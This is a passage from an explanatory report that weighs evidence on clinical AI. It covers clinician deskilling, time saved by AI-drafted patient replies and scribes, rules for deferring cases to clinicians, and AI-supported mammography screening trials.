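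Three months is also a very short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. If the effect is real, a change of habit seems more likely. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking the video. A doctor used to waiting for the marks may search less actively when there are none. That habit might be quick to reverse, but while it lasted the doctor would be less likely to notice what the AI had missed, which is when a reviewer is supposed to help.

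The fall was mostly in less dangerous growths. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the AI was introduced as before. They found cancer in 1.2% of patients after and 0.8% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Three years in Japan

A longer study found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, in matched groups of patients. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before it arrived kept improving, while those who had been weaker stayed about the same.

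The Japanese doctors continued to work without AI half the time, but that can't be the whole explanation for why they kept their skills, because the Polish doctors also continued to do some examinations without it. The Japanese study is larger and much longer, which counts in its favour, but it has its own weaknesses. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial, mentions that the study covered one hospital, left out beginners and had developers of the AI on the research team.

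*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter published in the same journal in February, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more of the larger and more dangerous growths, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing their attention to tiny ones. If so, patients would get worse care even though the average detection rate looked fine. However, the Japanese researchers did not assign patients to rooms at random, so sicker patients could have ended up in the rooms without AI. The randomised trials that Zhou summarises should carry more weight, and in those trials AI slightly increased the detection of advanced growths and cancers, from 11.5% to 12.7%.

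The largest recent study, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US health system for military veterans. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that received AI devices and fell slightly at 97 sites that didn't. The gain appeared among doctors of all levels of experience. But the study measured what doctors found when AI was available to them, so it doesn't show whether they became worse at detecting adenomas without it.

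On this evidence, experienced specialists may search less carefully after they get used to AI, but nobody has shown that they lose the skill permanently. No one has directly measured whether they become worse at catching an AI's errors either. All the colonoscopy studies of skill tested doctors working alone.

### People who never learned without it

Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Calafiore quotes an editorial warning that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until they have to work without it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students who tried an AI chatbot couldn't reliably tell when it was helping them and when it was misleading them. That is not surprising in second-year students, but today's students will be reviewing AI output within a few years.

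The European transplant society recommends structured training and regular "AI-off" practice, in which clinicians work without the software. This seems sensible and fairly inexpensive, but if the AI improves detection, patients seen on an AI-off day get slightly worse care. Practicing on simulated or past cases avoids that problem, at least for tasks such as reading scans.

Handing over whole tasks, like reviewing AI output, can erode clinicians' skills. *Ontological deskilling* describes a common account of how this happens, in which clinicians who delegate a task lose the chance to repeat it, make mistakes and correct them. By that account, handover could damage skills more than review does, because a reviewer still reads each case. For example, a doctor who receives finished patient histories gets little practice at working out what to ask a vague or embarrassed patient.

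Some doctors think this matters less than it seems. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, describes an earlier worry that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade said that 15 or 20 years later, they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

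The comparison works only if the new technology can also handle its own failures, as keyhole surgery eventually could for many complications. An AI that omits a question about a patient's medicines can't be relied on to detect the omission. Until it can, a clinic that hands over history-taking needs some doctors who still take histories, both to check samples of the AI's work and to see patients when the system is down. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told Tanner about such outages, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

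## Whether checking saves time or adds work

Hospitals buy drafting software largely to save time, but careful checking takes time too. Suppose the woman with the cough writes to ask whether she can take a cough syrup with her other medicines. Her doctor could type a two-line answer in 70 seconds. With an AI draft, the doctor might spend 20 seconds reading it and 35 seconds checking and shortening it, which saves 15 seconds. But if the doctor reads the draft, rejects it and types the two lines anyway, the draft has added 20 seconds.

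A hospital has to average over both outcomes. Let *u* be the share of drafts that clinicians use, *s* the seconds each used draft saves after reading, checking and editing, and *r* the seconds clinicians lose on each draft they don't use:

average saving per message = *u·s* − (1 − *u*)*r*

The drafts save time overall only if *r*, the time spent reading each unused draft, is less than *u·s*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of drafts used and *s* is the time each used draft saves. When clinicians use few of the drafts, even glancing at each unused one can take more time in total than the used ones save.

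### The cost of unused drafts

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) used computer logs to study how 75 health professionals in New York handled AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. The logs covered more than 55,000 patient messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff started from the draft 19.4% of the time. Their median response time was 331 seconds when they did and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch.

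Saving 24 seconds on 19.4% of messages averages 4.7 seconds per message across all messages. Staff left the other 80.6% of drafts unused, so the saving disappears if reading each of those takes about six seconds. This calculation treats medians as means, so it is only illustrative.

The six-second saving is small, and the researchers couldn't tell whether staff read the drafts they didn't use. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes their estimate that reviewing a draft added 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. If the message takes 20 seconds to read, the draft adds 27 seconds, so the saving would disappear once staff read more than about one in five of the drafts they didn't use.

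The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. If the 19.4% is a share of answered messages, staff used a draft for about 4 of every 100 incoming messages. The break-even point would then fall to about one second per unused draft, although staff may never have looked at many of the unused drafts.

The 24-second difference probably overstates how much time the software saves. Staff chose which drafts to use, and they may have chosen them for messages that were quick to answer anyway. Some of those who wrote from scratch may also have read the draft before rejecting it, so they could have been faster without AI. But TechTarget reports that the drafts let support staff handle more of the messages, which could save physicians time even if the hospital spends just as long on its inbox overall.

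Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the AI. The researchers suggest generating drafts only for messages where staff are likely to use them. By the formula, this would allow much more time for checking drafts that go unused. If staff used half the drafts and still saved 24 seconds on each one they used, they could spend up to 24 seconds on each unused draft before losing time.

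### More reading, less typing

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) had a better comparison group in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*. In 2023, they randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego Health to get drafts immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments worked without drafts throughout.

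Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8%. Physicians spent 5.9% less time replying, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their replies became 17.9% longer. Before getting drafts, the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying. On those figures, physicians spent about six more seconds reading and four fewer replying, so they saved no time overall.

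A draft may save so little time because the physician may still have to make the medical judgement and put it into words. In one exchange, a patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the AI drafted a 103-word reply that suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for the elbow. The physician kept the first sentence, which said it was good to hear that the knee had improved, and wrote the rest of the reply, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and asking the patient to come in for an examination first.

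Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, measured what happened when clinicians started from a draft and then threw most of it away. They followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch university hospital, who answered 919 messages over 16 weeks in 2024. The times are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals:

| How the clinician replied | Messages | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
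|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Draft, at least 10% kept | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Compared with clinicians who started with a blank page, those who kept a reasonable part of the draft took 19 seconds longer to begin and wrote for 14 seconds less. Their total time was four seconds shorter, which could be chance. Clinicians who discarded most of the draft took 14 seconds longer than those who started with a blank page. If these differences are real, the hospital needed 3.5 kept drafts to make up for the time lost on each discarded one, but it had fewer than one kept draft for each discarded one.

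Kept drafts also led to longer replies, with a median of 54 words against 34 for replies written without a draft. The shortest group of replies based on kept drafts had a median of 35 words and took 117 seconds, 40 seconds less than replies of about the same length written without a draft. This group had only 53 replies, which may have answered easier questions, but the results suggest that drafts can speed up writing and that clinicians then spend the time on longer replies. That time is well spent if the extra words explain something or reassure the patient, but not if they make an important instruction, such as to stop taking a drug, easier to miss.

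*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025. In live use, clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it, and measured time savings were inconsistent. One study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

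These measurements mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and better models should write drafts that need less correction. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 cancer patients' messages. They thought drafts from two systems the hospital ran itself were better than Epic's and would need less editing, though nobody timed the editing.

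Better drafts could save a lot of time. In the Dutch hospital, a draft that needed no changes would have saved nearly all of the 88 seconds of writing and still taken about 19 seconds to read. But the doctor has to check a draft to know that it needs no changes, and checking its medical content against the record may take longer than reading it.

### How much of a draft a doctor would keep

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much a clinician would have to change AI drafts by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages, but it didn't time any physicians.

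Dartmouth's announcement mentions 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The researchers used about 144,000 of these to adapt the models to the task. They tested the drafts on three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

A language model went through each clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the AI's draft. This gave two scores. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The researchers combined them into a single score, F1:

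F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the AI writes ten sentences and the doctor would have written four. If two of the doctor's sentences match two of the AI's, precision is 20%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 29%. The doctor would have to delete eight sentences and add two.

The real scores were lower. For one set of 300 messages, paid clinicians had written ideal replies without the usual time pressure. On these messages, small models that a hospital can run on its own computers averaged 7% precision and 26% recall without adaptation. The best adaptation methods raised the average F1 from 0.10 to 0.14.

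These scores probably overstate how much editing a doctor would do. Taken literally, they mean that a doctor would delete 93% of the draft and write three-quarters of the reply, which no doctor would do to a draft that was good enough. Two doctors answering the same message would write different replies, and either might serve the patient well. The scores also count a deletion as heavily as an addition, though deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing one can take a minute. But they leave out the time a doctor spends reading the draft and deciding what to do with it.

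How long checking takes depends on the kind of mistake as well as the amount of text. The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, but a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Replacing the text takes a few seconds, but the draft doesn't help with the harder task of thinking of pregnancy in the first place.

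Tim Burdick, a family physician who co-wrote the study, says colleagues find that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would substantially benefit physicians only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. The researchers plan to measure actual editing time next.

### Visit notes drafted from a recording

AI scribes ought to save more time than AI-drafted messages. Nearly every visit needs a note, so clinicians have less reason to throw drafts away, and a note takes longer to write than a two-line message. Clinicians also heard the conversation, so they can check the draft against memory.

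*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI scribes at UCLA. For two months, 238 physicians in 14 specialties had access to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to another scribe called Nabla, or to neither. Physicians with Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% relative to the group without a scribe. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could be chance.

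UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. Physicians without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe itself saved about 23 seconds per note. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save just under eight minutes.

That average includes many visits without a scribe, because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, it saved about 78 seconds per note it drafted. But physicians presumably chose visits that suited the software, so using it for every visit might not triple the benefit. The trial also doesn't show that Nabla is better than DAX, because the plausible range for DAX ran from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase.

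In a trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system, 66 clinicians started using a scribe from the company Abridge at three different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. With the scribe, they spent about 22 fewer minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Only clinicians willing to use the scribe could join, and their median use was 71%, according to Afshar and Baumann (2026) in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. That may be why they saved more time than the physicians in Los Angeles.

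Afshar and Baumann also checked whether a few extreme days had distorted the results. When they removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the time saved on notes barely changed. The reduction in work outside clinic hours was much less certain. It fell from half an hour a day to about 11 minutes when they removed the top 3%, and the true effect could then have been zero.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (*JAMA*, April 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who got an AI scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five US academic institutions. The scribes weren't randomly assigned, and at four of the institutions clinicians chose whether to have one. The researchers took the change in the first group's working time and subtracted the change in the second group's over the same period. This removes steady differences between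 the groups, but not the effect of anything else that changed for adopters around the time they got the scribe.

For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, the clinicians with scribes spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They had been spending more than seven hours in the system per eight hours of care, so the 13.4 minutes saved was about 3% of that time. Their work outside scheduled hours didn't clearly change. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

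The time saved varied widely around the average. Primary care clinicians saved 25 minutes in the record system, while surgical specialists saved about three, which could be due to chance. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on documentation. Only 32% of adopters used it that much, and some of the others presumably found it didn't help them.

All these studies compare AI with whatever clinicians were doing before, which for some was dictating to a human scribe. Those clinicians may have saved no time, since a person was already drafting their notes. The Wisconsin health system has since cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and reports that costs fell by $4.4 million.

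### Why clinicians report more relief than the time saved would explain

The benefit looks much bigger in surveys than in these times. HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. At Mass General Brigham it fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in 42 days, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal.

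Those are before-and-after comparisons, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But randomised trials also found less burnout and exhaustion. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% relative to the control group with both products, including DAX, which hadn't clearly saved any time. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the *JAMA* study, says the time saved is "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

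Correcting a text may be less tiring than writing one, even when it takes as long. Hu and colleagues report that, of 40 primary care clinicians who answered a survey about drafted messages, 72% thought the drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox. The same review describes *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a study of 162 clinicians. Their reading and writing times didn't change, but those who completed surveys reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load.

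A scribe can also improve the visit. A doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient, a benefit that records of keyboard time don't measure. Clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described paying more attention to patients and feeling less stress. Only ten clinicians were interviewed, but patients interviewed separately also found their clinicians more attentive.

Some of the relief may come from expectation, because doctors know whether software is writing their notes. Those who like a tool also have a reason to answer surveys in its favour. Nearly all the Wisconsin interviewees said they would be disappointed or might leave if they lost the scribe. Clinicians may also overestimate the time they save. In the study HealthDay describes, they reported 0.9 hours less documentation after hours, while computer logs in the *JAMA* study showed an uncertain reduction of about three minutes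 per eight scheduled hours.

A tool that makes work less exhausting is worth having even if it saves no time. But the work may feel less exhausting because the doctor is thinking less about what the note or message says.

### Whether the saved time comes from shallower checking

None of these studies measured both how long clinicians spent on the AI's drafts and how many of its mistakes they caught, so the timings are only weak evidence of how carefully they checked. Clinicians in the Dutch hospital took about 20 seconds longer to begin when they started from a draft. The drafts were about 50 words long, so 20 seconds was enough to read one properly. These clinicians saved no clear amount of time overall.

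In San Diego, physicians spent only about six extra seconds before replying. At an ordinary reading speed, that is enough time to read about 25 words. The two drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce in full are 103 and 160 words long. This doesn't prove that physicians skimmed, because some messages had no draft, and those who started from a draft could read the rest while editing, which counted as reply time.

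Logs can make poor checking look like efficiency. A doctor who sends a faulty draft unedited, as many did in the inbox experiment, saves almost all the writing time, and the hospital's logs record a fast reply from a satisfied user. To find out whether drafts save time safely, a hospital would have to measure the time and also either plant errors in some drafts or recheck a sample of what its clinicians sent.

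AI scribes save so little time that more careful checking could cancel the gain. At UCLA, they saved an average of 23 seconds per note, less than an extra half-minute of checking would have taken. UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often missing information or wrong pronouns, but they could report only the inaccuracies they noticed.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians are putting part of the time they save back into checking. In the *JAMA* study, documentation time fell by more than total time in the record system, so clinicians must have spent part of the saving elsewhere in the system. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have been reviewing notes for accuracy, answering messages or looking at test results.

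Evidence on the quality of the finished notes is mixed. Professional coders in Wisconsin compared notes with the diagnoses on the final bill and scored agreement at 6.87 out of 10 for AI-drafted notes, against 5.94 for notes written by clinicians. Higher agreement is useful for billing, but a note can support the right code and still leave out a symptom such as a cough. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reports another study in which humans wrote the better notes.

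### Answering patients' questions before surgery

A trial at the Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center found a much larger saving when AI handled part of the conversation with patients, who were men about to have their prostates removed because of cancer. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* describes how an AI system collected their questions, about 13 per patient, and wrote personalised answers. The patients also talked to a physician face to face.

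The researchers assigned patients by hospital room, 138 to AI-assisted communication and 130 to standard communication. Communication took 10.8 minutes with AI and 19.4 minutes without. Physicians rated their workload at 37 with AI and 54 without, where higher scores mean more work. Patients in the AI group were also calmer, with a median of 3.5 on a 21-point anxiety scale, compared with 6.5 in the standard group.

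This suggests that physicians can have shorter conversations with patients when the AI has already answered the routine questions. The researchers tried to keep physicians from knowing which patients had used the AI, though a patient could easily have mentioned it. It was also a mid-stage trial at a single hospital, and patients who share a room talk to each other, so the results are less certain than they would be with 268 separately assigned patients.

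If the 10.8 minutes doesn't include time spent reviewing the AI's answers, physicians could spend about 39 seconds checking each of the 13 answers before using up the 8.6 minutes they saved. That is enough time to read a short answer about catheters, but perhaps not to check an answer about blood thinners against the patient's record.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that AI answers alone, without a physician consultation, could improve patients' anxiety and mood. MedPath's *AI-LLM Communication Aid in Prostate Cancer Care (AI-CAP)*, which reproduces the trial's registration, lists only AI-assisted and standard communication as groups, so this analysis was not a randomised test of leaving the physician out. Lower anxiety also doesn't show that the answers were right, because a wrong answer can be just as reassuring. The team next plans to have the system identify questions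 it shouldn't answer and send them to physicians, who would then have fewer answers to review.

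## Checking only some cases, and having the AI check the clinician

A system that answers most questions itself and passes the rest to physicians needs a rule for choosing which to pass on. Computer scientists study such rules under the name "learning to defer". Madras and colleagues first framed the problem, according to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025). *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) analyses the basic version, in which a model either makes a prediction or leaves the decision to an expert.

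### When a case should go to a clinician

The expected loss from a decision is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm the mistake would do. A case should go to a clinician if:

AI's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of the clinician's time

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) defines the penalty for asking an expert in much the same way, as a fixed amount plus a further amount if the expert is wrong.

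Suppose a clinic applies this rule to the online forms in which patients describe their coughs. In this invented example, a wrong decision counts as a loss of 100 points, and the doctor's time as a loss of 2 points per form.

| Form | AI wrong | Doctor wrong | AI's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss plus time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cold | 1% | 1% | 1 | 3 | AI |
| Six-week cough, several medicines | 20% | 8% | 20 | 10 | Doctor |
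| Vague symptoms | 30% | 30% | 30 | 32 | AI |

Forwarding the vague forms in the last row only uses up time, because a doctor reading the same form would do no better than the AI, which is wrong on nearly a third of them. The patient needs an examination, which the clinic can add as another option. If a visit adds 15 points and leads to a wrong decision 10% of the time, its total is 25, which is better than the AI's 30. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the rule in this way, so that each case goes to the model or to one of several experts, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

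Hospitals rarely know how often their clinicians err on each type of case, and to find out they would have to ask them to judge many cases with known answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* notes that most research on these rules assumes such data already exist or can be collected without a tight budget. A simpler substitute is a cut-off on the AI's own certainty. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a system that refers a mammogram to a radiologist when its certainty is too low to rule out suspicious findings. Its developers tested it on 1.19 million past examinations.

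### Setting the cut-off

To set a cut-off, a hospital can run the AI on past cases with known outcomes and count how many serious problems score below each possible cut-off. It should then test its choice on different cases, because a cut-off tends to look best on the data used to choose it.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, shows what such a count looks like. Software called Transpara gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported these results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

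| AI score | Women | Cancers radiologists found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer took about 100 hours of reading among the scans with the lowest scores and four hours among those scored 8 or 9. It took about half an hour among those scored 10, even though two radiologists read each of them. Whether 100 hours is too much for one cancer depends on what the radiologists would otherwise do with the time. The radiologists knew the scores, so they may have looked less carefully at the low-scoring scans and missed some cancers.

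Researchers sometimes choose cut-offs to control the workload rather than by weighing harm against time. In one study listed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Dahlblom and colleagues chose a cut-off that would exclude about half of the scans, and another that would send as many scans to joint review as before. Targets like these don't guarantee that the number of missed cancers will be acceptable.

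A cut-off can fail because the AI's probabilities are poorly calibrated. An AI is well calibrated if it is wrong on about 1% of the cases where it estimates a 1% chance of error. If it is wrong on 5% of them, its expected loss on the ordinary cold is 5 points instead of 1, and a doctor should have seen the form. A cut-off can also fail when the AI is well calibrated on average. The AI might be wrong on 1% of short coughs overall but 20% of those in people taking lisinopril, and it can't identify these people if the form doesn't ask about medicines.

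A cut-off that worked well can also stop working when the patients, the scanners or the software change. Google's mammography AI did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. When researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough that they had to reset the cut-off, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A software update can have a similar effect. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, an older version of a mammography AI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Even with this improvement, a hospital that installs the newer version has to check what each score now means.

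Accuracy also varies a lot between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines studies using AUC, the chance that an AI scores a randomly chosen scan with cancer higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. The average AUC is about 0.89, but in a new setting it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73, which is poor, to 0.96, which is excellent. A screening programme therefore has to test the AI on its own patients rather than rely on the published average.

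### One radiologist or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need only one radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read each scan that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan it scored 10.

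Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the scores. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman for more tests, and that a high score would make them less likely to overlook a cancer. They were trying to make good use of the same influence that causes automation bias. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also provided marks showing suspicious areas, which the radiologists turned on only after reading the scan themselves.

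The detection and workload figures below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The last row counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Those numbers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

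| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms barely changed, partly because the radiologists rejected many of the AI's warnings. The researchers had told them to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously false, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them.

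It is easy to work out where the saving in readings came from. If two radiologists read a share *s* of the scans and one reads the rest, 100 women need 100(1 + *s*) readings instead of 200:

reduction in readings = 1 − (1 + *s*)/2 = (1 − *s*)/2

A 44% reduction implies that *s* is about 12%, but only 7.2% of the scans had a score of 10. Most of the gap comes from consensus meetings, in which two radiologists look again at a difficult scan, because the trial counted these as readings too.

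This design can never save more than half of the readings, because a radiologist still reads every image. A screening programme that already uses one radiologist per scan would save no readings. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final analysis, told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

### Whether the extra cancers mattered

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily good for patients. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are often aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction.

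This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved work. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, and the trial did not prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

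Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra ones were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. Early treatment may have saved some of those women's lives, but others may never have needed it.

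The types of cancer give reasons for both hope and caution. According to Hernström and colleagues, 23 of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the extra ductal cancers in situ were of the lowest grade. Radiologists also found 21 more invasive cancers of the more dangerous molecular subtypes. But of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, usually the slowest-growing. If AI leads to earlier diagnosis, fewer advanced cancers should turn up in later screening rounds. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

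The benefit may also depend on the radiologists. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use and trust the software, helped by seeing the test results of women they recalled. The increase could also be due to chance.

MASAI took place in one country, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says many Swedish regions have already started using the method. A larger trial launched in England in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

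### Scans that no radiologist reads

Of the first 244 cancers that radiologists found in MASAI, only six were in scans the AI had scored from 1 to 7. If the AI had cleared those scans by itself, it would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed those six cancers, or 2.5% of the 244.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tried this in Córdoba, Spain, in a trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). They used the same version of Transpara, which labelled scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading without AI, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same scans.

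The AI method needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. But it recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, or about 220 more women, which was more than the researchers had agreed in advance to accept.

The extra cancers were all found on scans that radiologists still read, because no cancer is detected on a scan the AI clears. The AI method missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, and removing the human reader accounted for fewer than half of these misses. The AI had cleared the scan in 11 cases, according to OncoDaily's article of the same name. In the other 13, two radiologists read the scan with AI support and still didn't recall the woman.

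The AI cleared 19,917 scans and missed 11 cancers that radiologists found, or about one in every 1,800 scans. The rate differed greatly between two types of scan. The AI missed two cancers among the roughly 10,800 ordinary mammograms it cleared, close to the Swedish rate of one in 5,000. It missed nine, or about one in 1,000, among the roughly 9,100 cleared tomosynthesis scans, which combine many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital should set separate cut-offs for the two types.

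If one radiologist had read all the cleared scans, the method would have found at most 11 more cancers and still saved about 32% of the readings. A screening programme can decide whether those cancers are worth nearly 20,000 extra readings. In a country with too few radiologists, they might prevent more harm by spending those hours on women with symptoms.

Radiologists also read every scan in the Spanish trial in the usual way, so no woman depended on the AI alone. That made the trial safe, but it meant the researchers couldn't compare interval cancers between the two methods. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers research up to 2025, concludes that the evidence doesn't support AI as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The Spanish results weaken that conclusion for low-risk mammograms, but a trial in which no radiologist read some of the scans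 would be much stronger evidence.

Eye screening has gone further. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous AI that checks photographs for diabetic damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Among 900 people with diabetes, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, with no specialist checking its results at the time. Missing about one case in eight would be a poor result if a specialist would otherwise have examined everyone, but screening by the AI could still be a large improvement for patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination.

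### When the AI checks the clinician

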